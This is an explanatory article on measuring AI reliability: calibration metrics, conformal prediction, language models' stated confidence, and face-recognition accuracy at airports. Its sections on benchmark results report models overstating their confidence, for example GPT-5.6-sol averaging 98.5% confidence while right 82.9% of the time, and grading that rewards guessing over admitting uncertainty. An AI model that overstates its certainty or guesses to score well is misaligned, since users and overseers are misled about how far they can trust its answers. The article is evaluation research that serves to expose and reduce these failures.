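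Giving a model more time to reason doesn't always help. It raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the 16-answer measure from 35% to 68%, mainly through better results on text and symbols. But in the older Qwen3 models, turning on reasoning lowered average accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3 points and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 11 points.

The gap is therefore closing on tasks that models have nearly mastered, while people keep giving them harder ones. In their comment on NIST's draft, the Princeton University researchers asked the agency to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of testing instead of optional. A buyer can do this on a small scale by running 50 of its own tasks five times each and counting how many succeed every time.

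## The difference between calibration and correctness

Repeated runs show how often a system succeeds at a task, but someone with a single answer wants to know how far to trust it. Even if the system's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, it doesn't establish whether any particular answer is right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration in a form equivalent to this:

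P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every confidence level c

A system is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence c, the share that are correct equals c. Calibration describes a set of answers, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that the system is miscalibrated.

### Same accuracy, different confidence

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. System A gives every answer 60% confidence. System B gives 50 answers 90% confidence, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 answers 30% confidence, and 15 of those are right. Both systems are perfectly calibrated.

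Someone who checks System B's 50 low-confidence answers will find 35 of its 40 errors. System A's confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so checking 50 of its answers at random will find only about 20 errors. Unlike System A, System B has discrimination, meaning that it gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

Two calibrated systems might give the same answer to the same question, System A with 60% confidence and System B with 90%. Neither figure is a mistake, because 60% of all System A's answers are right, and so are 90% of the half of System B's answers in which it has high confidence. Since calibrated systems can assign different probabilities to the same answer, calibration can't show that the answer is correct.

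System C is right 90% of the time, which makes it much more accurate than the other two, but it states 99% confidence in every answer. In 1,000 answers, its users would expect 10 errors and get 100. An office that checked only answers below 95% confidence would catch none of those errors.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. (Statisticians use "reliability" here to mean calibration.) A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. System C would appear as a single point at 99% confidence and 90% accuracy. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only five answers.

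Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Here is the calculation for 100 answers:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
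| 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.05, but readers can't tell from that figure alone that the system is overconfident in its most confident answers and slightly underconfident in its least confident ones.

To measure calibration, a tester needs only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), most benchmarks already supply both, but researchers still routinely publish new models without checking calibration. Accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), two language models had accuracies of 95.7% and 95.0%, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.123 and 0.039.

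### How bins distort the error

Underconfidence and overconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose half of a system's answers have 82% confidence and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 82% of the time. In a single bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Splitting the bin at 90% raises the ECE to 0.16.

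Narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance affects each bin's measured accuracy more. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to ten answers, there is only a 30% chance that exactly eight are right. Its accuracy differs from its confidence by an average of almost 10 percentage points with ten answers and about 1 point with 1,000. Because the formula counts every gap as positive, these chance gaps add up across bins instead of canceling.

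*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 test cases and 15 bins, and the measured expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently well above zero. The paper recommends bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths. The bias can also affect which method is chosen for correcting a model's confidence. Selecting by the usual ECE found the best of three methods for only three of ten image models, while selecting by the paper's own version found it for seven. This comparison is approximate because the paper had to estimate which method was truly best from curves fitted to the data.

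The bias affects some models more than others, which makes calibration rankings unreliable. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the bias tends to be smaller for more accurate models. In one family of image classifiers, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on how many bins the researchers used.

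Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins a test can support when forecasts are for continuous quantities, such as temperature. In an artificial example with 5,000 cases, the calibration errors switch back and forth 50 times across the range. Ten bins would hide these errors completely, while more than 303 would leave too few cases in each bin to detect them reliably.

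Some calibration findings hold for any reasonable number of bins. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that, in models that classify clinical conditions, calibration error stayed much higher for the positive class than for the negative class regardless of the number of bins. Testers who publish an expected calibration error (ECE) can check whether their own findings hold in the same way by reporting it for several bin counts.

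### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Each of System A's correct answers contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one 0.6² = 0.36, for an average Brier score of 0.24. System B's score is 0.15, which is better because lower scores are better. The difference reflects System B's discrimination, which ECE does not measure.

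In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Here n_k is the number of answers with confidence c_k, a_k is their accuracy, and ā is the accuracy over all answers. The first sum, which Murphy called reliability, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, which he called resolution, is a credit for separation, and it grows as accuracy differs more between confidence levels. The last term, which he called uncertainty, is the baseline score that a system would get by giving every answer confidence ā.

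| System | Accuracy | ECE | Miscalibration | Separation | Baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 90% | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

System C has the best Brier score because its accuracy gives it a much lower baseline. It is the only miscalibrated system, and its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) reports that misreadings of the score are common in clinical research. Taking a low Brier score as proof of good calibration would be one such misreading.

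Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the miscalibration part as the amount by which the score would improve if the tester replaced each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. For System C, changing every 99% to 90% improves the score from 0.098 to 0.090 and makes the system perfectly calibrated on those answers, but it corrects none of them. Developers can apply the same adjustment to future answers, bin by bin, though *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it will rarely bring the calibration error to zero.

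Splitting the Brier score into parts is uninformative when every answer has its own confidence, such as 83.1% or 83.2%. Each group then contains one answer, with an accuracy of 0% or 100%, so the miscalibration part equals the whole score. Testers therefore calculate the parts from bins, but Siegert explains that the binned parts may not add up exactly to the original score.

### Why honest probabilities need a proper scoring rule

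A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a probability p of being right and reports q. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the (q − p)² term depends on the reported probability q, and it is smallest when q equals the forecaster's belief p. If the forecaster believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 100% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

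Plain accuracy gives no incentive to report confidence honestly, because it ignores confidence. Some scores even reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than the squared difference, a system with a 70% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

ECE isn't proper either. A forecaster with System B's knowledge could report 60% on everything and keep a perfect ECE of zero, even though this would hide which answers are doubtful. It would also worsen the forecaster's Brier score by 0.09. NIST's quantum dot test uses the same squared penalty over three possible answers, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating its confidence.

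### Neural networks and overconfidence

Developers usually train classifiers with another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which penalizes low probability on the correct answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would produce perfect calibration. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that in practice the trained networks were often poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for a much older and less accurate design.

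The researchers suggested an explanation but did not claim to have proved it. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, but that extra confidence isn't justified on new images.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses that number using separate data. This is the same operation as changing a language model's temperature, but here it corrects the stated confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Since it doesn't change which category gets the highest score, the network made the same errors as before.

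In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated, although many people had drawn that conclusion from the 2017 result. Several of the newest designs were highly accurate and well calibrated, even without temperature scaling. Within most families, however, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images.

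They also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a system can refer low-confidence images to a person at a fixed cost. They compared two related networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total cost at any referral rate up to 70%. This is unsurprising given the small calibration gap, and it wouldn't settle a choice between a slightly more accurate network and a much better calibrated one.

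### How high accuracy hides poor calibration

A system that is right 98% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.02. Both figures look excellent, but the system assigns 100% confidence to every mistake.

*When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, ACL, 2026) compares small and large language models, trained further for text classification, with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident. Because correct answers dominated the averages, ECE and the Brier score sometimes made the language models look better calibrated than logistic regression. The paper proposes a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. This score showed much poorer calibration in the language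 models.

Two points complicate this result. The researchers treat logistic regression as a well-calibrated baseline, but *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) cites earlier work showing that it can be overconfident too. Also, a perfectly calibrated system can be highly confident in its mistakes. If it gives every answer 95% confidence, that includes the wrong ones, and a score that puts extra weight on mistakes can penalize it. Such a score is useful to people concerned about confident errors, but it doesn't measure calibration alone.

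Differences in accuracy distort comparisons of calibration between models. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a, its expected calibration error (ECE) is |a − q|. If two models always state 99% confidence, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.09 and 0.39, even though they express confidence in the same way.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to remove the effect of accuracy differences when comparing models' expected calibration error (ECE). The first compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. The second reweights one model's answers to match the other's accuracy, and the third has both models judge the same set of candidate answers. The paper reports 120 comparisons between larger and smaller models, or between models with reasoning turned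 on and off. In 72% of them, at least one method changed which model had the lower ECE. Using three methods makes a reversal more likely than using one, and the methods didn't always agree. Still, a lower ECE is weak evidence of better calibration when the models differ much in accuracy.

### Subgroups and changing data

A system can be calibrated overall and badly miscalibrated for some of the people who use it. Suppose the housing office's software sorts 1,000 emails, 800 in English and 200 in Spanish, with 80% confidence in each. It sorts 85% of the English emails correctly and 60% of the Spanish ones. That makes 680 + 120 = 800 correct, or 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the software is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the Spanish emails and underconfident by 5 on the English ones.

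Language models that answer medical questions show differences of this kind. NLP4Health Lab's *1 paper accepted at ACL 2026 (main conference)!* (2026) reports the lab's finding that accuracy and calibration were both worse when the question described the patient as homosexual, religious or both. For some combinations, such as a homosexual Catholic patient, the harm was greater than the sum of the separate effects, so checking one characteristic at a time would have understated it.

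Testers can calculate calibration separately for each group, but small groups make the estimates imprecise. Dividing 10,000 test cases into 20 groups and 10 confidence bins leaves an average of 50 per cell. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error in a cell of that size is almost 6 percentage points. Testers also face a limit in principle, because if every group contained a single question, only a system that was always certain and always right could be calibrated in all of them.

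Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If Spanish emails rise from 20% to 60% of the total, the software's accuracy at 80% confidence falls to 70%, even though the software hasn't changed. Minderer and colleagues found that the more researchers blurred or otherwise degraded images, the worse calibration became. The newest designs lost calibration more slowly.

Good calibration doesn't show that a system has sound reasons for its answers. Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, studied language models after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the influence of particular training data. The models' calibration error stayed low while they relied more on words that merely tend to occur with the right answer. A model that relies on such words may become poorly calibrated when they no longer occur with the right answer.

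### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses how often the set must include the correct one, say 90% of the time. Suppose the housing office sorts emails into repairs, noise, rent and other:

1. The office takes 99 emails that it did not use in training and whose correct categories it knows.
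2. For each email, it records the probability that the software gave to the correct category.
3. It sorts these 99 probabilities and takes the tenth lowest as a cutoff. Suppose this is 15%.
4. For each new email, the software returns every category with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives repairs 70%, noise 20%, rent 7% and other 3%, it returns repairs and noise.

The method works if the new email is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 emails is equally likely, as it is for random draws from one population. The probability for the new email's correct category is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The set misses the correct category only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time.

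This guarantee, called coverage, doesn't require the software to be accurate or calibrated. Poor software still reaches 90%, but by returning longer sets, which leave more work for the staff.

The 90% is an average over new emails and over possible choices of the 99. For a particular choice, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. Coverage can also differ between groups. If 80% of emails are in English and the rest are in Spanish, coverage of 95% for English and 70% for Spanish still averages 90%. The office can set a separate cutoff for each language if it has enough labeled emails in both.

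Even if 90% of all sets include the correct category, sets with only one category can be right less often. Suppose half of the emails get a single category and the other half get longer sets that always include the correct one. All the misses then fall among the single categories, so 20% of those are wrong. Staff would be most tempted to leave the single-category emails unchecked.

The guarantee no longer holds when the new cases stop resembling the old ones. Once the office opens an online form and tenants start writing differently, the 99 old emails are no longer exchangeable with the new messages. The software's sets will look the same as before, so the office would have to label some new messages to find out how often the sets still include the right category.

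## How well language models' confidence matches their answers

Unlike an image classifier, which outputs a probability with each answer, a chatbot outputs text, so a tester must obtain a confidence figure before checking its calibration. The method used to obtain that figure can change which of two models looks better calibrated.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, set out the main methods.

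| Source | What the tester needs | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold | How probable the exact wording was |
| Stated percentage | A prompt that asks for a number | The number the model writes |
| Hedging words | A second model to judge the answer | How doubtful the answer sounds |
| Agreement | Many answers to the same question, grouped by meaning | How often the model repeats an answer |

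A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Multiplying these probabilities would make every long answer look doubtful, so Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean instead. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the confidence is its cube root, 71%. This figure depends on phrasing as well as content, because a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which give the same answer.

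Any chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage, but that number is generated text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Confidence scores for hedging words such as "probably" depend on the model that judges them. Agreement among repeated answers to the same question doesn't rely on self-report, but measuring it takes many times more computation and can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

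The methods can therefore give different confidence estimates for the same answer. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date that is common on the web. It may give that date in all 50 samples, with high token probabilities, yet write "60%" when asked how sure it is.

### Accurate models with unreliable confidence

Tao and colleagues used every method in the table except agreement to test 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with subjects from physics to law. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. System A in the previous section, which gives every answer 60% confidence, has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. System B, which is equally accurate and also perfectly calibrated, has an AUROC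 of 0.81.

Highly accurate models did not always give useful confidence estimates. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but did poorly on both measures. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with reasoning turned on, was about 15 points less accurate but ranked near the top with all three methods.

Good calibration also did not guarantee that a model would give its wrong answers lower confidence than its correct ones. When the researchers took confidence from hedging words, a model's ECE was almost no help in predicting its AUROC. A buyer who chooses the model with the lowest ECE may find that its less confident answers are hardly more likely to be wrong than its more confident ones.

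Hedging words gave the best average results, about 10% better on both measures than the next-best method. Part of the advantage may be an artifact, because small models often didn't follow the instructions on how to answer, and the judge rated those answers as highly uncertain when many of them were wrong. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the study is better evidence of how these qualities differ than of how current systems perform.

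### Measuring agreement on open-ended questions

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, turned agreement into a calibration test called Sem-ECE:

1. The tester asks a model the same question 50 times.
2. A judge model groups the answers by meaning, so "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as one answer.
3. The most common answer becomes the model's answer, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence.
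4. The tester grades that answer and calculates ECE over all the questions.

Using the same samples to choose the answer and measure its share inflates the confidence. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in a set of ten samples will have an average share of 62%, though its true share is 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a held-out version, which chooses the answer from half of the samples and measures its share in the other half. It gave an equal or lower ECE in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. However, their analysis shows that a lower ECE isn't always closer to the true value, because the held-out version can overshoot when the two leading answers are moderately close.

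These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with the held-out version:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 |

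Claude is better calibrated than GPT-5.4 when measured by stated confidence, but worse when measured by agreement among repeated answers. Claude gave its most common answer about 84% of the time on average, far above its accuracy, but the confidence it stated was lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, no model was right more than 21% of the time, and the models often repeated the same wrong answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement on this test ranged from 0.44 to 0.67.

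Agreement had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations, so it was usually the better warning signal. But agreement doesn't show whether the percentages a chatbot gives users are calibrated.

### Results from the second half of 2026

*ConfidenceBench*, from July, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been at the scene, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best (lowest) score, 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Its stated confidence was usually either about 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident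 on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% of questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made up for the lower accuracy with more informative confidence. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to overall accuracy, would score 0.208 at the volunteer's accuracy and 0.143 at Gemini's. The volunteer's score was about half the corresponding baseline, while Gemini's was only 28% below its own.

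Later tests found strong overconfidence in a newer OpenAI model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September study of question-answering AI agents, reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers and got 82.9% of them right. The gap is more than four times the standard error. When the evidence was buried, the model stated less than 90% confidence on only five of 123 answers, and four of those five were wrong. Low confidence was therefore informative, but too rare to help a reviewer much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels and was close to calibrated, with mild overconfidence when the evidence was buried.

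*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model picked problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it settled. Letting the model pick its own problems doesn't explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated on the cases it rates at 50% or higher.

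### Comparing models of different accuracy

The two models described earlier always state 99% confidence but are right 90% and 60% of the time, so their ECEs of 0.09 and 0.39 differ only because their accuracy does. In Yang and colleagues' data, the more one model's accuracy exceeded another's, the lower its ECE tended to be by comparison, with a correlation of −0.67. They call their set of controls for this problem Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE).

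The researchers' default control reweights the stronger model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. Each right answer gets a weight of 60/90, or 0.67, and each wrong answer a weight of 40/10, or 4. This raises the stronger model's ECE to 0.39, the same as the weaker model's. As a check, they recommend comparing the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In 79% of comparisons, the two controls either both overturned the original ranking or both left it in place.

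Reweighting can also penalize a well-calibrated model. Suppose the stronger model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while the weaker one always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting the stronger model has an ECE of 0.30 and the weaker one still has an ECE of zero. ACE can help researchers study how models assign confidence to right and wrong answers, but ordinary ECE is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a model's stated percentages. Yang and colleagues tested only open models, so their reversal rates may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

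### Why training produces plausible falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this stage can lead to false statements even if every training document is true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, that no rule could predict. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods of the same kind. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets:

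Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Dividing the number of facts that appear only once in the training data by the number of training documents gives an estimate of how often the next document would contain a fact new to the model. This method goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability in total. The training data doesn't show which of those statements are true, and nearly all are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. If a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a calibrated model hallucinates at least about 19% of the time.

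The theorem assumes that documents are independent and contain at most one fact each, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt. "Calibrated" here means that the model generates each piece of information about as often as it occurs in ordinary text. The theorem does not cover the percentages a model states. A chatbot that guesses a stranger's birthday and gives the guess a 1 in 365 chance can be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense.

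Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times, and later training can reduce hallucination but make the model less calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the theorem to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, decline everything else and never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would not reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. *Innovation* (2026) gives further lower bounds on the hallucination rate.

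The effect of later training on calibration depends partly on how calibration is measured. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. Tao and colleagues found that both calibration and discrimination improved in Qwen3 models after later training. OpenAI measured confidence using the probability of a single answer letter, while Tao and colleagues used whole responses, stated percentages and hedging words.

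Developers can also reward a model for stating accurate confidence, but they can reward only the percentages the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) analyzes this problem. If a model almost always writes "95%", training seldom has a lower figure to reward. The paper's remedy is to first train the model on examples with more varied confidence.

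### Why grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. The 2025 paper surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading.

A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is:

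p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it will get 70 questions right and 30 wrong on average.

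| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it always guesses | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | −200 | 60 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

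Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered twice, compared its answers and declined if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered accuracy as well as errors. With the rule in the prompt, it improved every model's score at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

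The experiment shows that the way answers are graded can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, or that new scoring rules would change how developers train models. A model that guesses isn't necessarily overconfident, because it can answer every question and still report only 25% confidence in its guesses.

### What to report beside accuracy

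An auditor could publish ECE for calibration, AUROC for discrimination, and an abstention curve. To draw the curve, the auditor sorts the answers by confidence, removes the least confident ones step by step, and calculates accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and 77 are right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share of questions answered down to this level | Accuracy on those answers |
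|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 40% | 95% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 70% | 89% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 100% | 77% |

An office that needs at least 85% accuracy could accept the model's 70 most confident answers and give the other 30 questions to staff. The curve depends only on the order of the answers by confidence, so it would be identical if the model stated 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% instead. But an office that accepted every answer above 90% would then accept all 100. An office that uses such a cutoff therefore needs the calibration results too.

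An auditor can also test whether a model acts on its confidence. Following a suggestion in the 2025 paper, the auditor states a different confidence threshold each time and compares how often the model is right and wrong. If told to answer only when more than 75% confident, the model should get more than 75% of its answers right, apart from chance variation. A model could pass by declining nearly everything, so the share of questions it answers matters too.

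The results also depend on the prompt. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often gave a different confidence when the prompt was reworded, or failed to adjust it when the meaning of the answer changed. An auditor can check for both problems by repeating part of the test with reworded prompts and with answers changed in meaning.

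Testers also need a rule for responses from which they can't extract a confidence figure. Tao and colleagues left such responses out, ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored them as random guesses with 25% confidence, and Wang and colleagues counted them as 100% confident. Under the last rule, a model that often omits the percentage can look severely overconfident even if it never stated high confidence.

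## Accuracy after deployment in face recognition, medicine and weather forecasting

An auditor can measure accuracy, consistency and calibration without observing a system in use. Checking whether the results hold after deployment requires separate figures from airports, police forces, hospitals or hurricane seasons. Few operators publish such figures, and the available ones often measure something different from the original test.

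### Boarding a plane by face

In late 2018, the United States began a pilot in which a camera at the departure gate photographed each passenger and software searched for the face among photos of the people expected on the flight. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated this process for NIST with real border photos. They built 567 galleries of 420 travelers each from photos taken on arrival and searched them with photos taken on departure. They set each algorithm's threshold so that only 1 in 3,333 searches for people not on the flight would return a match.

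With one arrival photo per traveler, the best algorithm missed 0.13% of travelers, or about one person every two flights. With all of each traveler's arrival photos, six on average, the miss rate fell to 0.02%. A 2018 algorithm from NEC, which supplied the matching software for the US system, missed 1.29% with a single photo, which is five or six people per flight. A 2007 law calls for the government to verify the exits of 97% of travelers, and almost every algorithm met that standard in the simulation.

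These rates describe only the matching step. One author watched boarding at five airports in June 2019 and saw many other problems. Some cameras didn't trigger, or triggered only after the passenger had moved away and come back. Gate staff sent some passengers to have their documents checked by hand. The software matched some travelers to other people on the flight, which can make the right person's attempt fail later. It also matched airline employees to passengers when the employees wandered into the camera's view. The gallery can also be incomplete, because a first-time visitor may have no earlier photo and a newly married traveler may be on the passenger list under a different name.

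Grother and colleagues say that the government could get better estimates by observing boarding closely, or by giving a laboratory its actual photos and software. A 2019 plan to share the photos and software fell through, partly because of the pandemic. There is therefore no field measurement to compare with the 0.13%, and the airport visits show only what kinds of error that percentage leaves out.

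### Cameras and software together

The Department of Homeland Security comes closer to real checkpoint conditions by testing cameras and software together on volunteers at a site in Maryland. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes the department's 2022 "rally", in which 575 people walked past four camera systems in groups of two and four while others passed alongside. The department ran the photos through ten algorithms, giving 40 combinations of camera and algorithm. The best combination correctly identified 97.4% of people and the median one 93%. The worst identified about 60% for groups of four.

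Cameras caused about 97% of the errors and algorithms about 3%. If that split applied to the median system, the camera would account for 6.8 percentage points of its 7% miss rate and the algorithm for 0.2. The algorithm's share is close to the best results in NIST's simulation, so the laboratory's estimate of matching errors may well have been accurate for these systems too. But an airport that bought the highest-ranked algorithm and a mediocre camera would still have turned away many passengers.

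Accuracy scores can leave out camera errors. In the 2021 rally, 26 of 50 combinations scored above 99% on people without masks, but this measure covered only the photos that the cameras submitted, so a person whom the camera failed to photograph didn't count as an error.

Volunteers at a test site still differ from tired travelers with luggage. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that no independent organization publishes results from testing face recognition at a range of sites where it is in use. Some suppliers measure performance with their customers but often keep the figures private.

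### Police searches in Britain

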